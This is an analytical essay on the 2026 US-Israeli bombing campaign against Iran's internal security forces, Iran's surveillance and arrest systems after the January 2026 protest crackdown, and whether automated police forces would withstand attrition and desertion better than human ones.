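In 1991 the coalition bombed the army it was about to fight and did little damage to the forces that later crushed Iraq's revolts. In 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's police stations, militia bases and intelligence offices as well as its missiles, and their leaders urged Iranians to overthrow the government. The campaign was probably the fullest recent attempt to weaken a regime's internal security from the air. In November Iran's government was still sending armed patrols through the streets and executing people over the previous winter's protests.

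### The crackdown of January

The protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar in late December 2025 over the cost of living and grew into a nationwide revolt. Security forces crushed it on 8 and 9 January with assault rifles and machine guns.

Nobody has a reliable death toll. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* reports that one human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, 5,858 of them protesters, and was investigating another 17,091. Other estimates ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000, and Abdelilah and Métézeau give more than 30,000. Raha Bahreini, Amnesty International's lead researcher on Iran, said in November that Amnesty still could not say how many people were killed. She had no doubt that thousands died in less than 48 hours, according to Al-Monitor's *US-Israeli war created 'horrific' situation for Iranians* (2026).

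People did this killing, but machines helped to find protesters. Early in the protests, some Iranians received text messages saying the authorities had noted their presence at illegal gatherings. Researchers concluded that the government had most likely located them through their phones, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters*. After the shooting stopped, officials detained people and interrogated them for hours based on phone data and face recognition. Some Iranians said the systems had misidentified them.

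The security forces still had to send people to homes to make arrests. Reuters (2026) quoted a resident of north-western Iran whose brother and cousin were at home when plainclothes agents burst in. The agents arrested both men, took every laptop and phone, and threatened to arrest the whole family if anyone talked. By 28 January, the news agency cited in the briefing had counted 42,324 arrests.

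When the war began seven weeks after the massacre, the regime had recent evidence of which units would fire on a crowd. Many of the people most likely to lead another revolt were dead, in prison or on a list.

### What the bombs hit

On 28 February, the first day of the war, Donald Trump told Iranians in a video to take over their government once the bombing was finished. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 12 March that the attacks on the Revolutionary Guard and the Basij militia were meant to create the conditions for an overthrow (Associated Press, *Israel strikes Iran’s feared Basij from commanders down to street level*).

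By mid-March ACLED, an American organisation that records armed conflicts, had logged more than 900 US and Israeli strikes. At least 30 per cent of them hit sites linked to control of the population.

| Type of site | Strikes recorded by mid-March |
|---|---|
| Police | over 100 |
| Revolutionary Guard sites that may have a role in internal security | over 100 |
| Basij | over 70 |
| Intelligence | over 30 |
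| Local governors' offices | at least 12 |

ACLED probably groups many bombs into one entry. HRANA, an Iranian human rights agency based in America, counted more than 1,000 American strikes and 750 Israeli ones in the first 24 hours, according to The National's *Iran used war to intensify repression, report says* (2026). The 30 per cent is a share of recorded attacks, so the share of bombs that fell on the police could be higher or lower.

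ACLED also cites an estimate that about 4,000 security personnel had died, which is probably too high for the forces that control the population. The estimate comes from Hengaw, a Kurdish human rights group, which counted 4,300 dead in the first ten days, 390 of them civilians. The other 3,910 seem to be military dead of every kind, including soldiers and missile crews who had no role in policing.

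By 2 April at least 6,410 Iranian military personnel had been killed, according to Hengaw's *At least 7,300 killed in first 34 days of war* (2026). That is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of people who, according to ACLED, work for Iran's internal security services. If all the dead had belonged to a security force of only 200,000, it would have lost about 3 per cent of its people in 34 days. The American surveying firm NV5 replaces its drones at close to that rate each month, though they are not under attack. The 3 per cent figure leaves out the wounded, who may well outnumber the dead.

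The true losses could be much lower. HRANA had recorded only 1,221 military deaths by 7 April, along with 1,701 civilian deaths and 714 it could not classify, according to the Antiwar.com article *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign*. Hengaw accuses the authorities of systematically concealing military losses. This could explain some of the gap, since groups with different sources would miss different deaths.

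On 11 March Israel began attacking Basij militiamen in the street as well as their buildings. Drones struck Basij checkpoints in several parts of Tehran and in Karaj and Shiraz, and ACLED documented at least 15 such incidents in one day. Some Iranians helped by posting the locations of checkpoints and tagging the Israeli military's Persian-language account. Israel had also published a message urging the mothers of Basij members to save their children by getting them to put down their arms. ACLED thought the campaign might be meant to split the rank and file from the regime.

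Attacks on neighbourhood police stations killed many people who lived or worked nearby. Amnesty International's *Deadly US-Israeli strikes on densely populated Tehran neighbourhoods must be independently investigated* (2026) examined three strikes in Tehran that killed at least 41 civilians. The first destroyed a police station at about 9 p.m. on 1 March, when the cafés around it were open, and killed at least 20. On 9 March, strikes on a Basij base and the buildings beside it killed 16, including 12 members of one family. Four days later, a strike on another police station killed a couple and their three adult children.

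State media said that several police officers died in the first of these strikes. Amnesty found no reports of police or militia deaths in the other two. Iran's government may have hidden such deaths, or the buildings may have been nearly empty.

### Why control held

By the end of March, ACLED had recorded just under 100 incidents in which strikes on security or government sites in crowded areas harmed civilians or damaged civilian buildings. In many of these, the occupants had moved out before the strike. Police and militia units went to schools, mosques and sports complexes, and Hengaw also reported them in student dormitories. In nearly 40 cases, the attackers struck civilian buildings that security forces had taken over or that also served the military, such as some factories and research centres.

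Hengaw's figures are consistent with dispersal having saved lives. Its successive reports imply about 390 military deaths a day in the first ten days, 127 a day over the next 11 and 85 a day over the 13 after that. But the attackers may also have hit their best targets early or turned to factories and equipment, and Hengaw may have needed weeks to learn of later deaths.

The Basij could also work without instructions from the top. Israel killed its commander, Gholam Reza Soleimani, on 17 March. Hamidreza Azizi of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told the Associated Press that his death was unlikely to disrupt the militia, because most of its units run their own operations and the commander is largely a symbol of loyalty. ACLED noted that fewer strikes had hit the eastern and northern provinces, so the regime had largely intact forces there to draw on.

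Checkpoints were easy to replace. Many were a line of traffic cones and a few vehicles, and militiamen put some under bridges for cover. One Tehran resident counted five or six new ones in his neighbourhood. If a hundred neighbourhoods had five each, 15 strikes in a day would have hit 3 per cent of them, and the survivors of a strike needed only more cones to set up another checkpoint nearby. The militiamen searched cars for weapons, checked documents and sometimes demanded to search people's phones. Azizi said this work freed the professional agencies to gather information and make arrests.

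The regime also found more people. Officials described recruiting through the Basij's neighbourhood networks, and FDD's Long War Journal (2026) reported mass recruitment drives and the arrival of Iraqi militias. In the earlier stock model's terms, Iran's replacement rate for guards depended on volunteers and allies, so an embargo on parts could not reduce it.

These explanations may give the security forces too much credit, because no large crowd tested the forces. On 9 March, ISW's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) judged that the bombing had degraded internal security in Tehran and parts of western Iran. That judgment can be right even though the forces kept control, because a much weaker force can still control empty streets.

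The war helped keep the streets empty. People were sheltering from air strikes, and ACLED thought many were too exhausted by January's killings to protest again. On 1 March the Revolutionary Guard sent a text message saying it would treat any disruption of security as cooperation with the enemy. According to a rights group cited by Associated Press, security forces at one checkpoint shot dead two teenage brothers who had honked their car horn to celebrate the death of Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. So although bombing reduced the force the regime had, it probably also reduced the minimum force it needed.

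But sheltering cannot explain why no uprising came after the ceasefire of 8 April, when Iranians could go outside without fear of bombs, at least until fighting resumed. By then the fear of arrest and execution probably mattered more.

### Arrests after the bombing

In May Iran's police chief said his country had arrested more than 6,500 "traitors and spies" since the war began. Amnesty International's *Tortured, disappeared, executed* put arbitrary arrests at more than 6,000 over roughly the same period. The alleged offences included owning a Starlink dish, writing slogans in public and sending pictures of bombed buildings to foreign media. Amnesty also counted at least 39 people executed on political charges, 16 of them protesters.

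The police chief's total works out at about 83 arrests a day, compared with more than 1,300 a day during the month of protests, by the count in the briefing. The two totals come from different bodies and may not cover the same kinds of arrest, but the drop is so large that it is probably real. It might mean that there were far fewer protesters to arrest or that the police had lost some of their capacity, and the public figures are not enough to tell which.

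The repression continued through the summer. A ceasefire deal reached in June soon fell apart, and in August the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, gave command of the Basij to Hossein Taeb, a cleric who had led the militia when it helped crush the protests of 2009. Keath and Rising (2026) report in *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S* that Khamenei told him by decree to put more Basij members into social life and to use new technologies. They saw no sign of new protests, although many people were struggling to afford basic food.

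On 28 August the intelligence ministry announced the arrest of 30 people over the winter protests, according to ISW's *Iran Update, August 28, 2026* (2026). On 16 September, shopkeepers in several western cities closed for the anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death in police custody in 2022. Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026) reported that security forces spread out across those cities. They evidently still had people to send, but this was a small test, because patrolling streets of closed shops is much easier than facing a crowd.

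In October, Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described the fiercest repression in decades, drawing on more than 75 interviews with human rights experts, lawyers and ordinary Iranians. It found that the security and judicial apparatus was still hunting opponents despite months of attacks. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets. By then, at least 34 people had been executed over the January protests, according to a summary by Gooya News, a Persian-language site.

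By mid-November Amnesty had counted at least 39 of those executions. This total differs from the 39 in May, which included alleged spies and rebels as well as protesters. Bahreini also described pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns patrolling the streets.

### How a phone number becomes an arrest

Iran's police combine databases, cameras and informers, and each makes up for gaps in the others. According to Holistic Resilience, the process usually begins when a police officer, a Basij volunteer or a passer-by notices somebody and records a face, a number plate or a place. Members of the public can send such reports through a police app called Nazer. Police can also use a device that imitates a mobile mast and collects identifiers from nearby phones.

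None of this is much use until a database supplies a name. Shahkar links each SIM card to a national identity number, and Hamta registers the handsets. Other systems hold addresses, family ties, court records and bank details. A computer can then send a warning or a fine, or the police can visit the person at home. The volunteer on the street provides the first clue and no longer has to confront anybody.

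Identifying people had taken far more labour after the 2009 protests. *From Coercion to Code* recounts how the authorities published photographs of protesters they could not identify and offered rewards for their names. The authorities also promised to compensate shopkeepers with damaged property, and doctors who had treated the injured, if they filed complaints against unidentified demonstrators.

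The authorities kept using the databases to identify people during the war. Amnesty reviewed text messages that accused individual Iranians of getting round the internet shutdown and threatened to cut off their phones and prosecute them. The messages cited details such as their internet addresses or their use of a private network. In March the judiciary introduced a system called Saham to find and seize the property of supposed enemy agents, and by May the authorities had announced seizures from more than 750 people.

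The regime also kept asking for informers. During the war it sent text messages telling people to report suspicious activity. In September officials were inviting loyalists to send information about dissidents abroad to an online portal or a messaging app, according to The National's *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad* (2026).

Iranian authorities used several of these methods against Zahra, a 23-year-old student in Istanbul who had supported the protests on Instagram. Intelligence officers in Iran threatened to arrest her mother, and during one interrogation they showed her father a file of about 500 pages on her online activity and a list of everything he owned. The authorities also froze her Iranian bank account. Software could have gathered most of the file and the list, but officers had to visit the family repeatedly to make the threats frightening.

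### Whether machines would have done better

The simplest parts of Iran's security forces survived well, which favours the fragility view. A militiaman can sleep in a mosque and work the next morning with a rifle and some traffic cones, whereas a police drone needs a dock, electricity and usually a data link. Neighbours who told Israel where the checkpoints were could have reported a rooftop dock just as easily, and the police could not have moved it under a bridge in ten minutes. The regime could also recruit a new guard from the same street, while a replacement drone might have to come from China through a blockade.

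However, the attackers chose their targets to suit a human force. Against an automated force they would presumably have bombed depots, control rooms and repair shops, which might have been harder or easier to hit than men in schools. Small drones could also have been moved into schools and recharged there.

The war was also a poor test of how security forces cope with power cuts, the failure most likely to stop many machines at once. At the end of March, ACLED still described systematic attacks on power plants and other essential services as a possibility if the war grew. In September, Amnesty reported renewed American threats to attack power plants. Iran's security forces had relocated under bombing, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they had to do without the national grid for weeks, as Iraq's did.

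The surveillance that kept working supports the endurance view. The messages about private networks are the best evidence, because the police could not have written them from old records. Somebody was watching internet traffic during the war, matching it to subscribers and sending messages over a working phone network.

Other arrests are weaker evidence that the machines kept working. Police can search stored footage, so a video filmed in January can lead to an arrest in October even if a bomb has since destroyed the camera. The records become less useful, though, as people move house and change phones.

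Part of the Israeli campaign would also have had no effect on machines. A message to a militiaman's mother might persuade him to stay at home, and a drone strike on a nearby checkpoint might frighten him into it. If the bombing failed mainly because Basij members were unusually committed, a regime with less committed guards might have gained a great deal from automation. Reports of desertion suggest that commitment had limits even in Iran.

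On balance, Iran's experience favours combining automated surveillance with militiamen. The state used databases to find people whom militiamen would have missed, and militiamen kept a presence on streets where fixed equipment might not have survived. Iran's experience offers very little evidence about drones or robots replacing guards, because the country had few machines in that role. Its police fly drones to watch public places, and a pro-regime video shows drones filming protesters, but there seems to be no public account of how these drones fared in the war.

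### Damage that outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the Iranian government seems to know how much of the surveillance system the bombing destroyed. Abdelilah and Métézeau wrote three days after the first attack that it was still impossible to assess the damage. ACLED's later figures do not show how much was destroyed either, because they count attacks on buildings, and a strike on an intelligence office might destroy a room full of servers or only some abandoned desks.

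The number of working cameras is equally unclear. Israel had a reason not to destroy the ones it was watching through, and the regime has a strong incentive to claim that they all work.

Changes in the security forces' behaviour are indirect and ambiguous evidence of whether their digital systems still worked. Men at checkpoints may have searched phones by hand because those systems had failed, but such searches can also find things that no central database holds, such as a photograph of a bombed barracks. The authorities appealed for informers, but Iran was already collecting reports from the public before the war. A better test would compare how many automatic warnings went out each week before, during and after the bombing, and how many named the wrong person. Iran has published no such figures.

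### Whether Iran lost the war

Iran suffered heavy losses but was not clearly defeated. The first day's attacks killed Khamenei and dozens of other leaders, and at least 1,469 civilians had died by late July, according to the official count that Amnesty cites. Africanews' *Six months into Iran war there is no end in sight* (2026) described a stalemate in which Iran had gained powerful leverage by restricting oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. President Masoud Pezeshkian claimed victory in August.

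Bringing down the regime had been one of the war's main aims, according to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*. By late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the American government was trying to make Iranians poorer in the hope that they would revolt. This suggests that Washington no longer expected bombing alone to produce an uprising.

Iran was not clearly defeated, which limits what we can learn from the case about beaten rulers. Five weeks of heavy bombing did not disarm its large, dispersed and mostly human security force. But defeat also weakens such forces by making their members doubt that the ruler will last. An Iranian militiaman who survived until the ceasefire had seen the regime replace its dead leaders, keep fighting and bargain with the United States, so he had good reason to think it would still be there to pay or punish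 him. The Iraqi soldiers who walked home from Kuwait in 1991 had much less reason to believe that about Saddam.

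## Whether broken machines can do what deserting soldiers did

An attack can weaken a human police force by more than the number of officers it kills, because some of the survivors may desert. A ruler who has replaced officers with drones no longer risks that extra loss, since a bomb that destroys one drone removes only that drone from his force.

### What makes soldiers leave

Fear seems to trigger desertion more often than principle does. Koehler (2018), in *Going on the run*, interviewed Syrian army deserters living in Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon. Their moral objections to serving had built up over time, but fear for their own safety was more effective in making them leave. All of them had escaped, so the interviews do not show how many soldiers were just as frightened but stayed.

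Rulers can also cause desertion by trying to prevent it. Theodore McLauchlin's book *Desertion* examines the Spanish Civil War. According to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, threats of punishment can deter soldiers who have already tried to desert but are likely to provoke soldiers who have not.

Machines do not fail sooner because a ruler makes threats, but he also cannot keep them working with promises. Unpaid soldiers have often served for months because they hoped to be paid later, whereas a drone cannot fly once its battery is empty.

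### How desertion spreads

Whether one desertion leads to others depends on how many others each soldier needs to see leave first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to a garrison.

Suppose that each of 100 soldiers will desert once a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one soldier at each. The soldier with threshold 0 deserts first, which leads the soldier with threshold 1 to desert, then the soldier with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have left. Now suppose that the soldier with threshold 1 needs to see two desertions instead. The first soldier still leaves, but the other 99 stay because each of them needs to see at least two desertions.

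In general, let F(x) be the share of soldiers whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have deserted by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and desertion stops where F(r) = r. The two garrisons are almost equally loyal, so a ruler who knew the average soldier's opinion of him could not tell which one would collapse.

Real soldiers are less predictable than this. One may leave because his mother is ill, whatever the others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a little randomness of this kind to the model. In one set of simulations, groups of 100 people had thresholds that clustered around 25. Without randomness, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled, but with it practically every group reached full participation. An army in which most soldiers would leave once a quarter had gone may therefore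 be close to collapse even if it looks calm. Randomness helped much less in groups of ten, so the small staff of an automated force may be less likely to set off a mutiny by chance.

Battle records also suggest that soldiers copy one another. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, studied 597 battles in 82 wars between 1939 and 2011 and found that soldiers surrendered in larger numbers when more of their comrades had surrendered recently. When recent surrenders in the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher on a logarithmic scale, a moderate effect. Surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy had almost as large an effect, 0.24, which is hard to explain by one army's bad food or bad officers.

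Surrendering to a foreign army is different from refusing to shoot at a crowd, and a soldier who refuses at home has no enemy lines to cross. But Lehmann and Zhukov argue that the basic process is the same for surrender, desertion and defection, because in each case a soldier who fights on while the others leave takes the risk for nothing.

### Why machine failures seldom spread

A drone does not stop working because another drone has stopped. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others. About two will fail in a typical month, and the chance of ten or more failing is about one in 30,000.

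Suppose instead that the drones never fail individually but all depend on one control centre, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing each month. The average loss is still two drones a month, but the ruler loses none in most months and all 100 at once about every four years. A shared point of failure therefore turns one small event into the loss of the whole force, roughly as a run of closely spaced thresholds does among soldiers.

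Some machine failures spread from one machine to the next. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload. When some drones break, the rest have to fly more hours and wear out sooner, though this takes months. The closest parallel to desertion is probably a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

A worm could spread through a fleet more reliably than desertion spreads through a garrison. Soldiers differ in courage and loyalty, so they differ in how many others must desert before they will, and a gap between these thresholds can stop a wave of desertion. Machines with the same software have the same flaws, so a worm that can take over one can take over any other it can reach. In Granovetter's terms, they all have a threshold of 1. Macy and Evtushenko describe a human group like this, in which everyone would follow one person but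 nobody will go first. A fleet with such a flaw could work normally for years until a hacker got into the first machine.

### The cost of centralising control

A ruler who fears disloyalty has good reason to create shared points of failure. If one control room directs all the machines, he has to trust only the people in that room. He can choose them himself, pay them well and watch them closely. But an enemy then has to find only one building or break into only one system.

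Rulers have usually done the opposite with human forces. *From Faraja to Sepah* (Williams, 2026) describes how Iran built several security forces after the 1979 revolution to avoid relying on any single one. *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (Good Authority, 2026) notes that many governments create parallel forces to balance the army, often with better pay and equipment, and fill them with the soldiers most likely to stay loyal. In the threshold model, this could stop desertion from spreading, because a militiaman may take little notice of what conscripts do.

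The same approach could work for machines. A ruler could buy from several suppliers and give each fleet its own software, power supply and control room. If ten control rooms each had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing in a month, he would practically never lose them all at once. However, he would need ten trusted crews instead of one. A disloyal crew would control a tenth of the machines, which Davidson thought might be enough for a coup if the rest of the force did nothing.

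The safer arrangement depends on whether the ruler has more to fear from his own staff or from a foreign enemy. In peacetime a coup may look like the greater danger, so many rulers would probably centralise. This would be hard to undo once a war had started, because separating the fleets takes time and new equipment.

### What happens to the weapons

A soldier who changes sides weakens the ruler more than one who dies. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 armed men and the opposition has 1,000. If the enemy kills 3,000 of the ruler's men, he still outnumbers the opposition by seven to one. If those 3,000 join the opposition instead, his advantage falls to less than two to one.

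Deserters can also bring training and organisation. In Syria, some soldiers who left early in the civil war formed the Free Syrian Army, according to the Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors*. But it took more than ten years of fighting, as well as sanctions and a major offensive by another rebel group, to bring down Bashar al-Assad, so even armed deserters may achieve little quickly if the ruler has strong allies.

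A wrecked drone gives the opposition some spare parts at most. An intact one may be useless without the right codes, although a technician who changed sides could supply them. A foreign enemy that had broken into the control system could also give the opposition control of the machines. The opposition would then gain them faster than any army could change sides, but it would depend on a foreign government that could take them back.

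### After a ceasefire

Some machines disabled in a war can work again almost as soon as the fighting stops. An undamaged drone can fly again within an hour of the power returning. But a destroyed data centre may take more than half a year to repair, as Amazon's did, and an importer may wait longer for new drones if an embargo continues.

Desertion is harder to reverse once it is public. An officer who stayed at home for a week can come back and say he was ill, but one who has shot at his commander cannot. The ruler can offer deserters an amnesty, but neither he nor their comrades can know what they will do in the next crisis. He does not have this problem with a broken drone, which will follow orders as reliably as before once it is repaired.

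If most of the machines were idle rather than destroyed, a ceasefire could therefore let a ruler restore much of an automated force before the opposition organised. By contrast, the soldiers who rebelled in Basra in 1991 were still armed and hostile after the coalition stopped fighting, and Saddam had to defeat them.

### Whether misrule matters

Defection can hold a ruler accountable for how he has governed, since soldiers have families who suffer from his decisions, but this link is weaker than it sounds. Max Margulies, a political scientist who wrote the Good Authority article with Emily Stranger, studied more than 36,000 days of protest around the world between 1997 and 2015. He found that conscript armies, whose soldiers should have closer ties to the public, used violence against protesters as often as volunteer armies did, and that governments were more likely to send conscript armies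 to deal with protests.

Governments don't recruit evenly. They may exempt or exclude groups they distrust, and they can use a favoured force for the worst work. A ruler can therefore impoverish most of the country and keep his guards loyal by treating them well. Defection probably follows most reliably when a ruler neglects his own soldiers and guards.

Attrition depends on the enemy's strength and the ruler's stockpiles, and has even less to do with how the ruler governs. If a powerful neighbour attacked without cause, a mild government would lose as many machines as a cruel one. A ruler who caused a famine without starting a war would not lose any machines this way.

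A ruler can also lose a war without suffering much damage at home. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and surrendered them to Britain in June. Britain did not bomb the Argentine mainland, so the war would not have damaged any police drones there. General Leopoldo Galtieri still lost power within days because his fellow generals turned against him, and elections followed in 1983. If he had personally controlled an automated force large enough to hold Buenos Aires, the generals might have had no way to remove him.

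### When attrition could take the place of defection

Attrition can have the same effect only if an enemy can reach the machines and is willing to keep attacking them. In Iran the bombing lasted 40 days. *America and Israel against Iran* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that Iran was resilient enough to impose a growing burden on the United States, and that this eventually brought about the ceasefire. An enemy decides when to stop based on its own aims and the burden of fighting, and may stop before the ruler's police are as weak as his opponents need them to be.

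Forty days is a short time in the earlier stock model. If the enemy destroyed half of the remaining machines every month, the illustrative ruler would still have about 8,000 of the original 20,000 after 40 days, well above the assumed minimum of 5,000. To reach that minimum in 40 days without hitting a shared point of failure, the enemy would have to destroy about 65 per cent of the remaining machines every month.

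Somebody also has to be ready to take power while the machines are down. If a blackout stops them for three days, the opposition has only that long to act, and it may not even know that the drones are grounded. Unlike broken machines, soldiers who desert can tell people what is happening in the barracks, and some will lead the revolt themselves.

Iran's opposition was poorly placed to use such an opening. Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, reports that government supporters held rallies every day after the bombing began and opposition movements inside the country could not come close to matching them. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, said in January that more than 100,000 people in the security forces and ministries had signed up as potential defectors. Holly Dagres, who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis, knew of no government that had offered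 to vet them, and an unvetted list is a weak basis for taking over a country.

Attacks that break the machines can also make people less willing to rise up. Asadzade describes how strikes on civilian areas and Donald Trump's suggestion that Iran's map might change turned some people's attention from revolution to security. One young woman, whom security forces had beaten at earlier protests, joined a pro-government rally because she feared that Iran would be occupied or divided. We can't tell from such accounts how many people felt this way, and fear of the police kept others from saying what they thought. Mutinies don't have this effect, because soldiers can desert without anyone destroying a neighbourhood.

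The Insider's *Not on the brink* argued before the war that protests and airstrikes were unlikely to bring revolution in Iran unless the armed forces split. There has been no uprising since then, which fits that argument. If it also holds for automated forces, their opponents have a worse chance, because loyal machines cannot split. An enemy would have to destroy or stop nearly all of them, or find a way to divide the few people who control them.

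### The reported desertions in Iran

In March 2026 several outlets reported that members of Iran's security forces were deserting. *Iran braces for internal unrest as US and Israeli attacks persist* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) cited unconfirmed reports of rising desertion in the Revolutionary Guards and the police. The reasons given were lost communication with command centres in Tehran, anger that men in the field were exposed while senior commanders sheltered, and cash shortages. If the reports are true, broken equipment had begun to cause defections.

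The details come mainly from Iran International's *Desertions, shortages and army-IRGC rift strain Iran’s military* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. They said some army units had received 20 bullets for every two soldiers and lacked food and drinking water, and that groups of soldiers had left their bases for nearby towns. Guards missile units were also short of food and had communication failures, but commanders put missile parts ahead of rations. Five days later Iran International reported that about 350 police had left one base and that absence or desertion in some units was close to 90 per cent.

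Almost everyone who made these claims wanted the regime to fall or to look weak. Iran International is an opposition outlet, and Pahlavi had advertised there for defectors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which publishes the Long War Journal, has long campaigned for pressure on Iran. Israel and the United States were fighting Iran when the Israeli military claimed that Iranian missile crews were refusing to go to launch sites and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "widespread desertions". *‘Nothing to Save’* (Weiss, 2026) reported that a Basij commander had thrown his phone into the rubble of a bombed building so that the regime would think he was dead. The commander told this to a taxi driver, whose account reached the press through Maneli Mirkhan, an activist whose group helps would-be defectors leave. Iran's government had the opposite interest, and its internet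 shutdown made the claims hard to check.

Observers with less at stake saw little sign of collapse. European and Arab officials told The Washington Post in early March, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that there were no reports of significant defections. Asadzade also found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership. The Washington Institute counted only five high-level defections, all by diplomats or civilian officials and two of them before the war. Dagres thought the lower-level cases were better described as shirking or desertion and had not changed the course of the war. Her caution carries some weight because she wanted more Iranians to defect.

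These accounts may be compatible, since hundreds of policemen can go home without any general changing sides. Even if the figure of 350 is right, it would be less than 0.2 per cent of the security force of 200,000 assumed earlier.

The 90 per cent figure may also include men who had dispersed rather than deserted. In Liberties' *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026), a riot police officer said in mid-April that no more than one or two people remained on each military base because the others had spread out to places such as hospitals and malls. A Tehran resident quoted in AFP's *Israel says struck checkpoints of Iran paramilitary force Basij in Tehran* (2026) said that even the smallest police stations had closed, so officers had nowhere to go except the checkpoints. Someone who saw an empty barracks could easily have concluded that its men had deserted.

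The riot policeman said that he and his colleagues were angry and afraid to stay at their posts. His phone number had changed six times since the bombing began, and every week a new superior arrived and then vanished. Yet he was still serving, so fear does not always lead to desertion. He is only one anonymous source, and as a member of the Kurdish minority who was willing to write secretly to a journalist, he may be unhappier than most.

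Lost communications may have both caused desertion and limited its spread. A commander who cannot reach his men cannot easily punish those who leave. But soldiers also need to hear of other desertions before they copy them, and the internet was down. The Basij commander who pretended to be dead would not have encouraged anyone to follow him, since his comrades would have counted him as a casualty. Many men could have deserted this way without setting off the chain in Granovetter's example.

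The regime's survival also gave Iranian soldiers less reason to leave. In Middle East Forum's *The Ceasefire Illusion*, an opposition figure who once advised Pahlavi accepts that the state's institutions held together. Sleiman (2026) reports in *The Militant Republic of Iran* that the new supreme leader gave top military posts to hardliners in August. Golkar concludes in *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner* that Iran's future depends on whether the Guards stay united. For a mostly human force, cohesion still seems to matter more than how much equipment survived.

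### Calling people back

On the return-to-people view, a ruler who runs short of machines will have to ask people for help, and some will refuse. Iran offers a partial test, because it tried to find more people during the war. Iran International reported that the Guards called up reserves in March and that many did not show up, some of whom used the time to help their families move towards the border. It said the Guards then recalled some retired men and promised amnesty to prisoners who cooperated.

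Other recruitment is better documented. On 26 March a Guards official in Tehran announced that a campaign for volunteers was open to anyone aged 12 or over, according to Amnesty International's *Iran*. The use of children at checkpoints suggests that the regime was short of willing adults, though it may also have wanted to display popular support. It found substitutes for at least some of those who stayed away. So the people a ruler needs can refuse, as the view predicts, but he can then turn to boys, convicts and foreign militiamen, who may be worse at the job but have fewer reasons or chances to refuse.

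A ruler who had automated the police would probably find this harder than Iran did. Iran had never dismissed its militiamen, and it could reach them through existing mosques and neighbourhood networks. In the earlier made-up example, a ruler with 10,000 officers needs another 30,000 after a third of his machines fail. He would presumably have kept his most loyal officers when he automated, so the 30,000 would come from those he had trusted less and dismissed. After ten years many would be too old, and nobody would have trained their successors. According to PRIO's review, McLauchlin traces soldiers' willingness to fight to bonds of trust, which men who had just met would not have had time to form.

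But the ruler's recruits would also have easier work. His remaining machines could still identify the leaders of a protest and show him which recruits had met them. He might need only enough men to make arrests, and could send them out in small groups that never learned how many others had refused. In the threshold model, hiding desertions from other soldiers can be as useful to a ruler as making those soldiers loyal.

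There is even less evidence about the people who keep machines working. The nearest case is the Israeli claim about missile crews, who operate machines rather than repair them. Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) repeated the claim that some crews refused to go to launch sites for fear of air strikes. But the same update counted nine waves of missiles fired at Israel since the previous update, about the usual daily rate. Either few crews refused or Iran had enough others to replace them.

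A ruler short of repairers might find fewer replacements than one short of soldiers, since a boy of 12 can stand at a checkpoint but can't rebuild a motor controller. He would also have to divide scarce supplies between the machines and the people who maintain them. If Iran International's sources are right, Iranian commanders chose missile parts over food. The same choice in an automated police force could keep the drones flying a few more weeks but give the mechanics a reason to leave.
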